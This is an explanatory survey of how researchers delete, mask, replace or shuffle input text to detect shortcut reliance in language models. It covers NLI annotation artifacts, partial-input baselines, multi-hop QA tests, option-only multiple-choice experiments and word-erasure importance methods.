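# Dropping, masking and shuffling input text to detect and reduce shortcut reliance in language models

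## What a shortcut is and how a corrupted input can reveal one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it fails when the link between cue and answer changes. Language models pick up many such cues. A model that relies on them can still score well on a test, because test questions usually contain the same cues as training questions. To find shortcuts, researchers can delete words from the input, hide them or scramble their order, and then check whether the model still answers correctly. Training on text altered in these ways can also discourage a model from relying on shortcuts.

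*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard account of shortcuts. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned location instead of shape. It did very well on an in-distribution test, which used new pictures with the same layout. On an out-of-distribution test, where position no longer predicted the label, its accuracy fell to chance. The paper also distinguishes the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a network learns, since a given model may not take a shortcut that the data offers.

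### "Not" as a sign of contradiction

Much of the research on shortcuts in text concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of saying whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, print this item:

- Premise: A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock.
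- Hypothesis: A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.
- Label: contradiction.

Selling sticks means taking money for them, so a reader who compares the two sentences will answer "contradiction". A model can give the same answer without comparing them, because the hypothesis contains "not", and in this kind of data that word alone makes contradiction likely.

The reason is how people wrote the items. The one above comes from SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. For both, paid crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis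 that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Negating something in the premise is a quick way to write a false sentence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the same explanation and reports that the word pair "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions in the data it examined.

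Researchers usually measure the negation cue in MNLI by counting hypotheses that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", leaving out "not". *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports that about 7% of the hypotheses in a training set of 206,175 pairs contain such a word. Of those, 76.1% are contradictions, compared with 33.3% of all pairs. The cue is therefore strong but rare, and it is sometimes wrong. For example, one MNLI hypothesis states that a sum of relief money "was still not enough" to solve a problem, and its label is neutral.

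*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used this cue to split MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of negation. After training on MNLI, BERT, a 2018 language model, averaged 82.5% accuracy on the test set, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 65.7%. Reliance on negation would produce a gap of this size, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the smallest group (entailments with a negation word) had only 1,521 training examples and a model may do badly on rare examples for other reasons.

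A shortcut can be a writing style as well as a single word. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) rewrote reviews of restaurants and other businesses so that formal language went with high ratings and casual language with low ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 41.5% on a test set with the link reversed. A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without any training. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) added a trigger word to the worked examples in a prompt. OPT-13B's accuracy then fell by 20.6 points, from 96.0%, on film reviews where the trigger pointed to the wrong answer.

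Two further NLI datasets were designed to counter the cues that crowd workers leave behind. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which targets word overlap. In MNLI's training data, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed (2,158 cases, versus 261 where it is not). HANS includes pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence uses only words from the first but is not entailed by it. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance is 50%. On the items where overlap misleads, four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10%. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, for which annotators kept writing hypotheses until a model mislabelled one, and other people then checked the intended label. They repeated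 this for three rounds against progressively stronger models. ANLI has equal numbers of the three NLI labels, so chance is 33.3%.

### Writing down a corruption

Corrupting an existing test set requires only a rule, while building a dataset like HANS requires a guess about the cue and a lot of work. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) write a corruption as T(x, δ), where x is the input, T is the rule and δ is a random choice made independently of the input and its label. If T shuffles words, δ is their new order. If T deletes every noun, δ is not used. The independence matters because a rule that deleted more words from contradictions than from other items would make the deletions themselves a new cue.

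The four common operations are dropping, which deletes text without a trace; masking, which leaves a visible placeholder; replacing, which puts other text in the gap; and shuffling. Each can act on words, sentences or a whole field such as the premise. The results below show each operation applied to the bamboo-stick premise, split into three short sentences.

| | Words of the hypothesis | Sentences of the premise | The whole premise |
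|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | A woman is taking money for any of her sticks. | A woman is selling bamboo sticks. They are on a loading dock. | The model gets the hypothesis alone. |
| Masking | A woman is BLANK taking money for any of her sticks. | A woman is selling bamboo sticks. BLANK. They are on a loading dock. | BLANK |
| Replacing | A woman is now taking money for any of her sticks. | A woman is selling bamboo sticks. The dog barked. They are on a loading dock. | The dog barked. |
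| Shuffling | sticks for not woman her taking any a of money is | They are on a loading dock. A woman is selling bamboo sticks. She is talking to two men. | Premise and hypothesis change places. |

Dropping "not" leaves a nearly fluent sentence that the premise supports, so a model that now answers "entailment" is right but is marked wrong if the researcher scores it against the old label. Masking the word partly avoids this problem, but it adds a symbol the model may never have seen in that position. Replacing the premise also changes the right answer, usually to neutral. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) checked 50 randomly re-paired items by hand for each dataset. The old label no longer held for any of the MNLI items. In SNLI, where many captions describe similar subjects, such as men, women and dogs,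 neutral was correct for only 70%.

Puli and colleagues describe the ideal corruption for exposing a shortcut. If T removed everything the task is about and left the cues alone, every prediction better than chance would have to come from the cues. Real corruptions fall short of that. Replacing the whole text with noise would remove the cues as well, and in NLI nobody can mark the part to remove, because the relation between two sentences is not contained in any particular set of words. The choice of rule therefore determines what a test can find. Removing the nouns from the hypothesis above leaves "A is not taking for any of her", which makes little sense to a person but still contains "not". A rule that kept only nouns and verbs would delete that word.

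### Corrupting the test data, the training data or both

Researchers can corrupt the test data, the training data or both. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tried all three by removing nouns from MNLI. It used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that needs further training for each task. RoBERTa scored 87.8% when trained and tested on uncorrupted text.

Corrupting only the test data measures how much of its score an existing model keeps without the removed words. RoBERTa's score fell 15 points, to 72.8%. The model may have lost information it needed, or it may have behaved erratically on text unlike any it had seen. Elazar and colleagues reject this design as a measure of reliance because the score alone is not enough to separate these two explanations.

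When both the training and test sets are corrupted, corrupted text is no longer unfamiliar to the model at test time. The score, 77.7% here, then indicates how much the remaining text reveals about the label. It reflects the data more than the original model, because it comes from a different model that was trained to use whatever cues remain. A familiar example is the partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested on only part of each item, such as the hypothesis without the premise.

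Removing nouns only from the training data tests whether a model needs them there to learn to handle complete text. Apparently it hardly does, since RoBERTa trained this way reached 85.8% on the clean test set. Nouns could still be important to the task, because RoBERTa had already processed a great deal of ordinary text before it saw any MNLI item and probably had little left to learn about them. Recent models often answer from a prompt without any training on the task, so researchers can use only the first design or imitate the others by putting corrupted examples in the prompt.

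### The retained share

A raw score after corruption is hard to read, since a model that guesses still gets a third of three-way items right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report the share of the above-chance score that survives:

R = 100 × (corrupted score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

An R of 100 means no loss of accuracy, 0 means a fall to chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. One of the models tested, Qwen3.8-27B, has a clean MNLI accuracy of 88.9% and an R of 63 without nouns, after correcting for its shift towards one answer on corrupted text. Its clean accuracy is 55.6 points above the chance level of 33.3%. Since 63% of 55.6 is 35.0, its corrupted accuracy is 33.3 + 35.0, or about 68%. On a task with two labels, the same accuracies would give an R of only 47, because more of the 68% could come from guessing.

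R is harder to interpret when the clean score is low, because small fluctuations in accuracy cause large changes in R. On MNLI, a one-point change in this model's accuracy changes R by 1.8 points. For OLMo 3 7B, which averages 51.4% on clean ANLI, the same change moves R by 5.5 points.

### Not needed and not used

If a score stays the same after a corruption, the removed information was not needed for that score, but the model may still use it when it is present. Suppose a model can recognise the bamboo-stick contradiction either from "not" or from the meaning of "selling". It can still use "not" when the premise is removed. If "not" is removed instead and the old label is kept, the model may still detect the conflict between selling and refusing money. Neither test shows which cue the model used when it had both. An unchanged average can also hide individual answers that changed in opposite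 directions.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of text by changing what the text means and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For a hypothesis about a girl riding an ox in a desert, they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have repeated its old answer. RoBERTa, trained on complete items, gave the new correct label in about 73% of cases. It therefore often used the premise, even though a version trained without premises had labelled 70% of the ordinary test set correctly.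 However, when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment, it gave the new label only 42% of the time.

Results for other models and datasets are less reassuring. Elazar and colleagues replaced the premise with one from an unrelated item and counted how often a model changed its answer from "entailment" or "contradiction". Models trained on MNLI did so in 47% to 82% of cases, so they often kept an answer after its premise was gone. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage does not answer, the figure was above 97%, even though models trained on only part of each item also scored very well there. A strong cue in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model depends on it. A model could also pass the swap test without doing the task, simply by counting shared words, because unrelated texts share few.

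The same caution applies to current models. The eight large language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested kept between 36% and 70% of their above-chance MNLI score without nouns, but this does not prove that they ignore the sentences. The same models scored 93% to 98% on clean text from 148 new items, which were based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026 and written to avoid the best-known cues, so they can draw the inference when those cues are missing. On MNLI, cue and inference so often lead to the same answer that the score does not show which one a model used.

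## Withholding the premise, the question or a supporting sentence

If the premise of an NLI item is missing, nobody should be able to say what follows from it. A model that still labels such items much better than chance must be using something else. Partial-input baselines rest on this reasoning. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher removes a part of the input that the task requires, trains a new model from scratch on the rest and tests it on items cut in the same way. The researcher then compares the score with what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. That reference score can be high. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still had an F1 score of 50.1 on SQuAD2.0 after every question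 was deleted, because it always replied "no answer", which is correct for about half of the items. (F1 measures how well the words of the given answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

### Labelling hypotheses without their premises

In 2018, two groups trained NLI models on hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent, a neural network that processes words in order. Both models did far better than always guessing the most common label. The InferSent results for MNLI are from its development set.

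| | Commonest label | fastText, no premise | InferSent, no premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

A stronger model does only slightly better with the hypothesis alone. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, BERT labelled 70.1% of SNLI items correctly without premises and 88.3% with them. That gives a retained share (R) of 67, so a model that never sees a premise can still get about two thirds of the above-chance score.

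SNLI hypotheses contain cues to the label besides negation. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones tend to add a purpose or an adjective such as "tall". Contradictions often contain "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph. Length is also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions to crowd workers, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a hypothesis entailed by "Two dogs are running through a field".

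Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six. One of the six concerns properties of the participants in an event, such as whether someone was aware of it. The model scored 86.6% on that dataset, while the best published result using both premise and hypothesis was 80.6%. The largest gains over the most common label were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written hypotheses specifically.

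These scores describe the data, so Gururangan and colleagues also tested three NLI models on complete items. They divided each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had mislabelled. The best model, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI. They conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. That is plausible, but the hard items may be harder for other reasons too, and DIIN still labelled most of them correctly.

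Srikanth and Rudinger treat a high hypothesis-only score as no more than a warning. They imagine teaching a person a task from examples that contain giveaway cues. The person has to use the cues if the premises are hidden, but may learn to do the task properly if the premises are shown.

Besides rewriting SNLI premises, Srikanth and Rudinger experimented with defeasible NLI, where a model judges whether a new sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 65% from the new sentence alone, where chance is about 50%. They then took 300 items that a model could solve with cues and rewrote the hypothesis to reverse the correct label. The RoBERTa model trained on complete items gave the new label for about 75% of them. A word-counting model that also saw complete items did so for only 24%, so the edits had not just introduced new giveaway words.

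The same distinction matters when language models judge the work of other models. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies judges that search the record of an AI agent's failed run for the error. It tests whether a judge relies on a cue by moving the cue elsewhere in the record and leaving the error in place. If the judge changes its answer, the cue must be the reason, because nothing else is different.

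### Cues that need both parts

A baseline that scores at chance doesn't clear a dataset either. To show why, Feng and colleagues added code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. The code words worked like this:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
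| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so a single code word does not predict the label. A model given only premises or only hypotheses therefore cannot exploit the code, but a model given both can label every item correctly without using the sentences themselves.

Something similar happens in the real data. Feng and colleagues gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these items, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". BERT now correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training items included smiling children and cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word appears useless to a human reader. That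 is debatable here, since a person might also guess that a boy in front of a camera is smiling. Either way, a hypothesis-only baseline could not have found the pattern.

Filtering a dataset to remove shortcuts has limits. The wrong options in SWAG, a multiple-choice test about how a described situation continues, were chosen to fool a set of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of each item. BERT still solved the test easily when it saw complete items. Filtering can also create cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction example whose hypothesis contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it would again help to predict the label.

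### Answering from one paragraph

In reading comprehension, researchers can withhold a single paragraph or sentence and leave the rest. This helps test whether multi-hop questions require facts from several places, as they are supposed to. Each question in HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, comes with two Wikipedia paragraphs that should both be necessary, plus eight distractor paragraphs meant to make the search harder.

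Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that cannot connect paragraphs. It reads each of a question's ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer from each and keeps the one from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain an answer. Its F1 score was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. However, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the answer there without learning which animal the reserve protects.

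People can also use this shortcut. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of these linked questions and withheld one of the two paragraphs each was meant to require. The students' F1 score was 82.1, compared with 87.4 for a group that saw all ten paragraphs. The researchers checked 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs, while another 35 could be solved with one because the distractors were weak. On questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model mostly scored close to chance.

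As a possible remedy, Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their model had mistaken for the source of the answer. They also retrained the model on questions with distractors chosen this way.

| F1 score of the single-paragraph model | Original distractors | New distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with original distractors | 67.1 | 46.8 |
| Trained with new distractors | 59.1 | 60.1 |

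After retraining, the model regained 13 points on the new test but lost 8 on the old one. It still could not connect two paragraphs, so the gain came from adapting to a different set of distractors, not from better multi-hop reasoning.

A specially built model shows only that shortcuts are available. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, wanted to know how much of an ordinary model's score they could account for. One of their questions asks which country gained independence in the year the Cold War began. A model should find the year, 1947, and then look for a country that became independent in that year. It could also just pick the only country in the text whose independence has a date. If the context C contains two supporting facts, f₁ and f₂, the test works as follows:

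1. Run the model on C without f₁, and separately on C without f₂.
2. Of the two answers, keep the one in which the model has more confidence.
3. For each question, take the lower of two scores: the score of this answer and the model's score on the complete context.

The average is how much of its score the model can reach without seeing the two facts together. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n supporting facts into two groups, and the test uses the one that gives the highest score.

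XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an F1 score of 71.9 on HotpotQA. It could get all but 17.5 of those points from the separate contexts. A much simpler network had about the same remainder, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from the part of the score that does not require combining facts. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It kept nearly its whole score, as expected of a model that cannot combine facts across paragraphs.

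Trivedi and colleagues read these figures as the amount of disconnected reasoning a model does. Strictly, the figures show how much it can do, since XLNet may still combine the facts when it has both. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test also penalises a model that can recall the missing fact from training. This would matter more for current language models, which can recall facts such as when the Cold War began without being given the paragraph.

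The remedy was to make recognising a missing fact part of the task. Each question appears three times, once with both supporting facts and twice with one of them missing. A model gets credit for its answer only if it also recognises which of the three contexts are sufficient. The complete version omits an irrelevant paragraph so that length does not become a cue. XLNet, trained to do as well as possible without connecting the facts, scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new version, so the change weakens the shortcut but does not remove it.

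Keeping a single sentence is a more drastic cut. Sugawara and colleagues kept only the sentences that shared the most words with the question. On the first version of SQuAD, BERT's F1 score fell from 91.5 to 68.5, so a large majority of those questions required little more than finding the right sentence. On HotpotQA it fell from 63.6 to 16.9. This larger drop does not show that HotpotQA needs multi-hop reasoning, because the rule may delete the answer itself. For example, the paragraph that gives the bonobo's former name shares few words with a question about a nature reserve, so the rule would probably remove it. Sugawara and colleagues explain that if one model succeeds on the cut text, the question is solvable without the missing part, but one model's failure does not show that the part is necessary.

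### Choosing an answer without the question

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can remove even more of the input, because a model can pick an option without seeing anything else. Sugawara and colleagues tested BERT on five multiple-choice datasets, first without the passage and then without the passage or the question. The last column gives the retained share when only the options remain.

| | Chance | Complete item | No passage | Options only | R, options only |
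|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25% | 52.7% | 40.3% | 29.9% | 18 |
| MCTest | 25% | 87.8% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 16 |
| MultiRC | 50% | 78.0% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 26 |
| RACE | 25% | 68.8% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 23 |
| SWAG | 25% | 85.4% | 71.7% | 62.1% | 61 |

BERT was trained on complete items, so these figures probably understate how well it can answer from the remaining text. Training it on SWAG without the passage raised its score without the passage from 71.7% to 74.9%.

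Large language models can choose correct answers without seeing the question, even with no training on the task. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) prompted four models with a few worked examples, all without the question. Across three benchmarks, the models scored higher than always choosing the most common answer would in 11 of 12 cases. The highest score was 58.5%, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style might be enough to tell them apart.

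The researchers then looked for other explanations. To test for memorised answers, they showed the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them. Only a model that had memorised the letter of the correct answer could do well, and the scores were hardly better than the baseline. This rules out memorisation of the letters alone, though a model might still have memorised the text of the right answer. The researchers also had the models judge each option separately. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options.

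Finally, each model had to guess the missing question and then answer its own guess. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. Replacing the guess with a random question lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the guesses contained useful information. The researchers examined 43 ARC guesses by LLaMA-2 that had an answer among the options and had led to the correct one. Of these, 42% had the same meaning as the original question.

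That finding complicates the use of partial-input baselines, which depend on the model being unable to recover the withheld text. A model that works out the question from the options and then answers it has used much of the knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 multiple-choice items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning in writing first. All of them scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (27 in the paper's introduction) when models saw the complete item, and in 15 when they saw only the options. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy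 without the question rose only slightly as its reasoning got longer.

On SuperGPQA, a few models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. Their scores on the complete test could therefore have come entirely from the answer options. The gap between scores with and without the question widened noticeably when models wrote out their reasoning.

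To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items from three models, half of which had led to the correct answer. A second labelled 20 of them independently and agreed in 93% of cases. They identified five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false
- noticing what some of the options have in common
- guessing the question
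- using a shallow cue, for example choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Only the last of these bypasses the skills that the questions are meant to test. It was also the only strategy clearly associated with wrong answers on ARC, while no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, its guess matched in only 9% and 13% of cases.

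These percentages apply only to the cases in which a model tried to guess the question, so they do not mean that 83% of all successes came from reconstruction. It is also unclear whether the models guessed the question before choosing an option. A model might choose the right option for some other reason and then write a question to fit it, and that question would often match the original too. The written reasoning did pass several checks. In one, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning more than 90% of the time which option a model had picked. This shows that the reasoning and the choice agree, but not that one produced the other.

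Changing the options gives stronger evidence about a particular item. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

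*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audits multiple-choice tests by checking whether models can reconstruct a withheld question. Three models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question, and another model compares their guesses with the original. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and their guess does not match. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of items from the options alone, but only 6% met the stricter definition. The share meeting it was 31% for HellaSwag and 23% for SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models.

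The stricter rule may miss too many flawed items. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items on the web, so a model that "guesses" the question correctly may be remembering it. Even if the model does infer the question, the item does not test whether a model has read it. The automatic comparison is also imperfect, as GPT-5 correctly judged whether a guess matched on 82% of 271 human-labelled items. The 6% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often shallow cues alone were enough on TruthfulQA, but weak evidence of how many items work as intended.

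Reconstruction may also explain a result about reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), reward models scored solutions to mathematics problems with some of the text removed. Deleting the problem changed the scores relatively little, while deleting all the steps and leaving only the final answer changed them most. The title suggests that the models judge whether a solution is internally consistent and give little weight to whether it solves the problem. However, a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it starts from, so a model can often infer the problem. A fairer test would pair each solution with a different problem, for which it is clearly wrong, and check whether the score falls.

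## Removing single words to find what one prediction rests on

Withholding a premise or a question gives one score for a whole dataset. To find out why a model gave a particular answer, researchers delete one word, rerun the model and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. They repeat this for every word, restoring each one before deleting the next. They call this method leave-one-out, or erasure. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) proposed it as a general way to explain neural networks that process text.

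If a model gives the label y to a text x, the score for word i is:

importance of word i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

Li and colleagues used a variant of this formula, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. The score is negative when deleting a word makes the correct label more likely. This happened with "skip" in a positive film review that urged readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", so the network had probably learned to treat the word as a sign of a bad review.

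### Two cues that hide each other

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and one review reads "A tedious film. 3/10". The probabilities below are invented.

| Text | p(negative) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A tedious film. 3/10 | 0.98 | |
| A film. 3/10 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| A tedious film. | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| A tedious. 3/10 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| A film. | 0.55 | 0.43 |

"Tedious" and "3/10" each score close to zero when deleted alone, because the one that remains is enough for the model to make the same prediction. Only deleting both shows that they matter. A researcher who deleted one word at a time would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the rating. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT, after training on IMDB film reviews, uses ratings as a shortcut and largely ignores the rest of a review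 that contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10".

Li and colleagues found the same problem inside their networks. They represented each word by 50 numbers from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors, and erased one number at a time by setting it to zero. One of the 50 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another became dominant, and removing both did not lower accuracy.

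One solution is to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the answer. Li and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. Checking every set is rarely possible, since even a 20-word text has more than a million sets of words.

### Deleting words until the answer changes

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the unimportant words instead. Their method, input reduction, removes the least important word, recalculates the scores and repeats as long as the model keeps its answer. To save time, they estimated importance from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's vector. They also tried several deletions at each step to find the shortest text that still produced the same answer.

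"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" shortened questions from SQuAD, hypotheses from SNLI and questions about pictures from VQA, leaving the passage, premise or picture complete. On average, 2.3 words of a SQuAD question, 1.5 words of an SNLI hypothesis and 2.3 words of a VQA question remained. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

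People did much worse on most of the shortened texts. For each task, the researchers took 200 items that the model had answered correctly and gave the full and shortened versions to separate groups of crowd workers. The last column below shows the results after extra training to make the models less confident on such fragments.

| Human accuracy (F1 for SQuAD) | Full text | Shortened text | Shortened text, after extra training |
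|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

In one example, a passage says where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word deleted was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Leave-one-out would expose this fault, because it gives a low score to the word that identifies the team, but it can miss faults that appear only after several deletions. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted, so a word's score applies only to the exact text in which it was measured.

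Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to assign low confidence to meaningless text. Shortcuts in the data may also contribute. When the researchers gave shortened SNLI hypotheses to a second network of a different design, it predicted the same label as the first 81.3% of the time. A quirk of one network would be unlikely to carry over so often, so some of the remaining words were probably cues that both networks had learned.

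The extra training maximised this sum:

Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ H(p(· | x′))

The first part rewards correct answers on ordinary texts x. The second part rewards uncertainty on shortened texts x′, because the entropy H is highest when a model gives every label the same probability. λ sets the balance between the two parts. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, and the shortest texts that preserved the answer grew to 5.0 words on SQuAD, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

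Prompts for current models also contain a lot of redundancy. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt Minimization* that prompts cut to a minimum often produce outputs comparable to those from the full prompts.

### When the damaged text is merely strange

The main objection to all these methods is that the model may just be reacting to unfamiliar text, a problem whenever researchers corrupt only the test data. Damaged text can also cause answer bias, a drift towards one answer regardless of the input.

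Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that unfamiliar input can greatly reduce the accuracy of image recognition. Their network labelled 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. Networks trained from scratch on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed. The gap may be smaller for short texts, since images are very repetitive, but the problem exists there as well. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found that RoBERTa, after ordinary training, did worse with every input word masked than if it had always given the most common label.

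Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual form of the objection is too weak. For one trained model, removing the word clearly caused the output to change. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such texts means asking about a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but it may not. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask. Every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask, which it never saw during this training. That output depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training, so the score does too.

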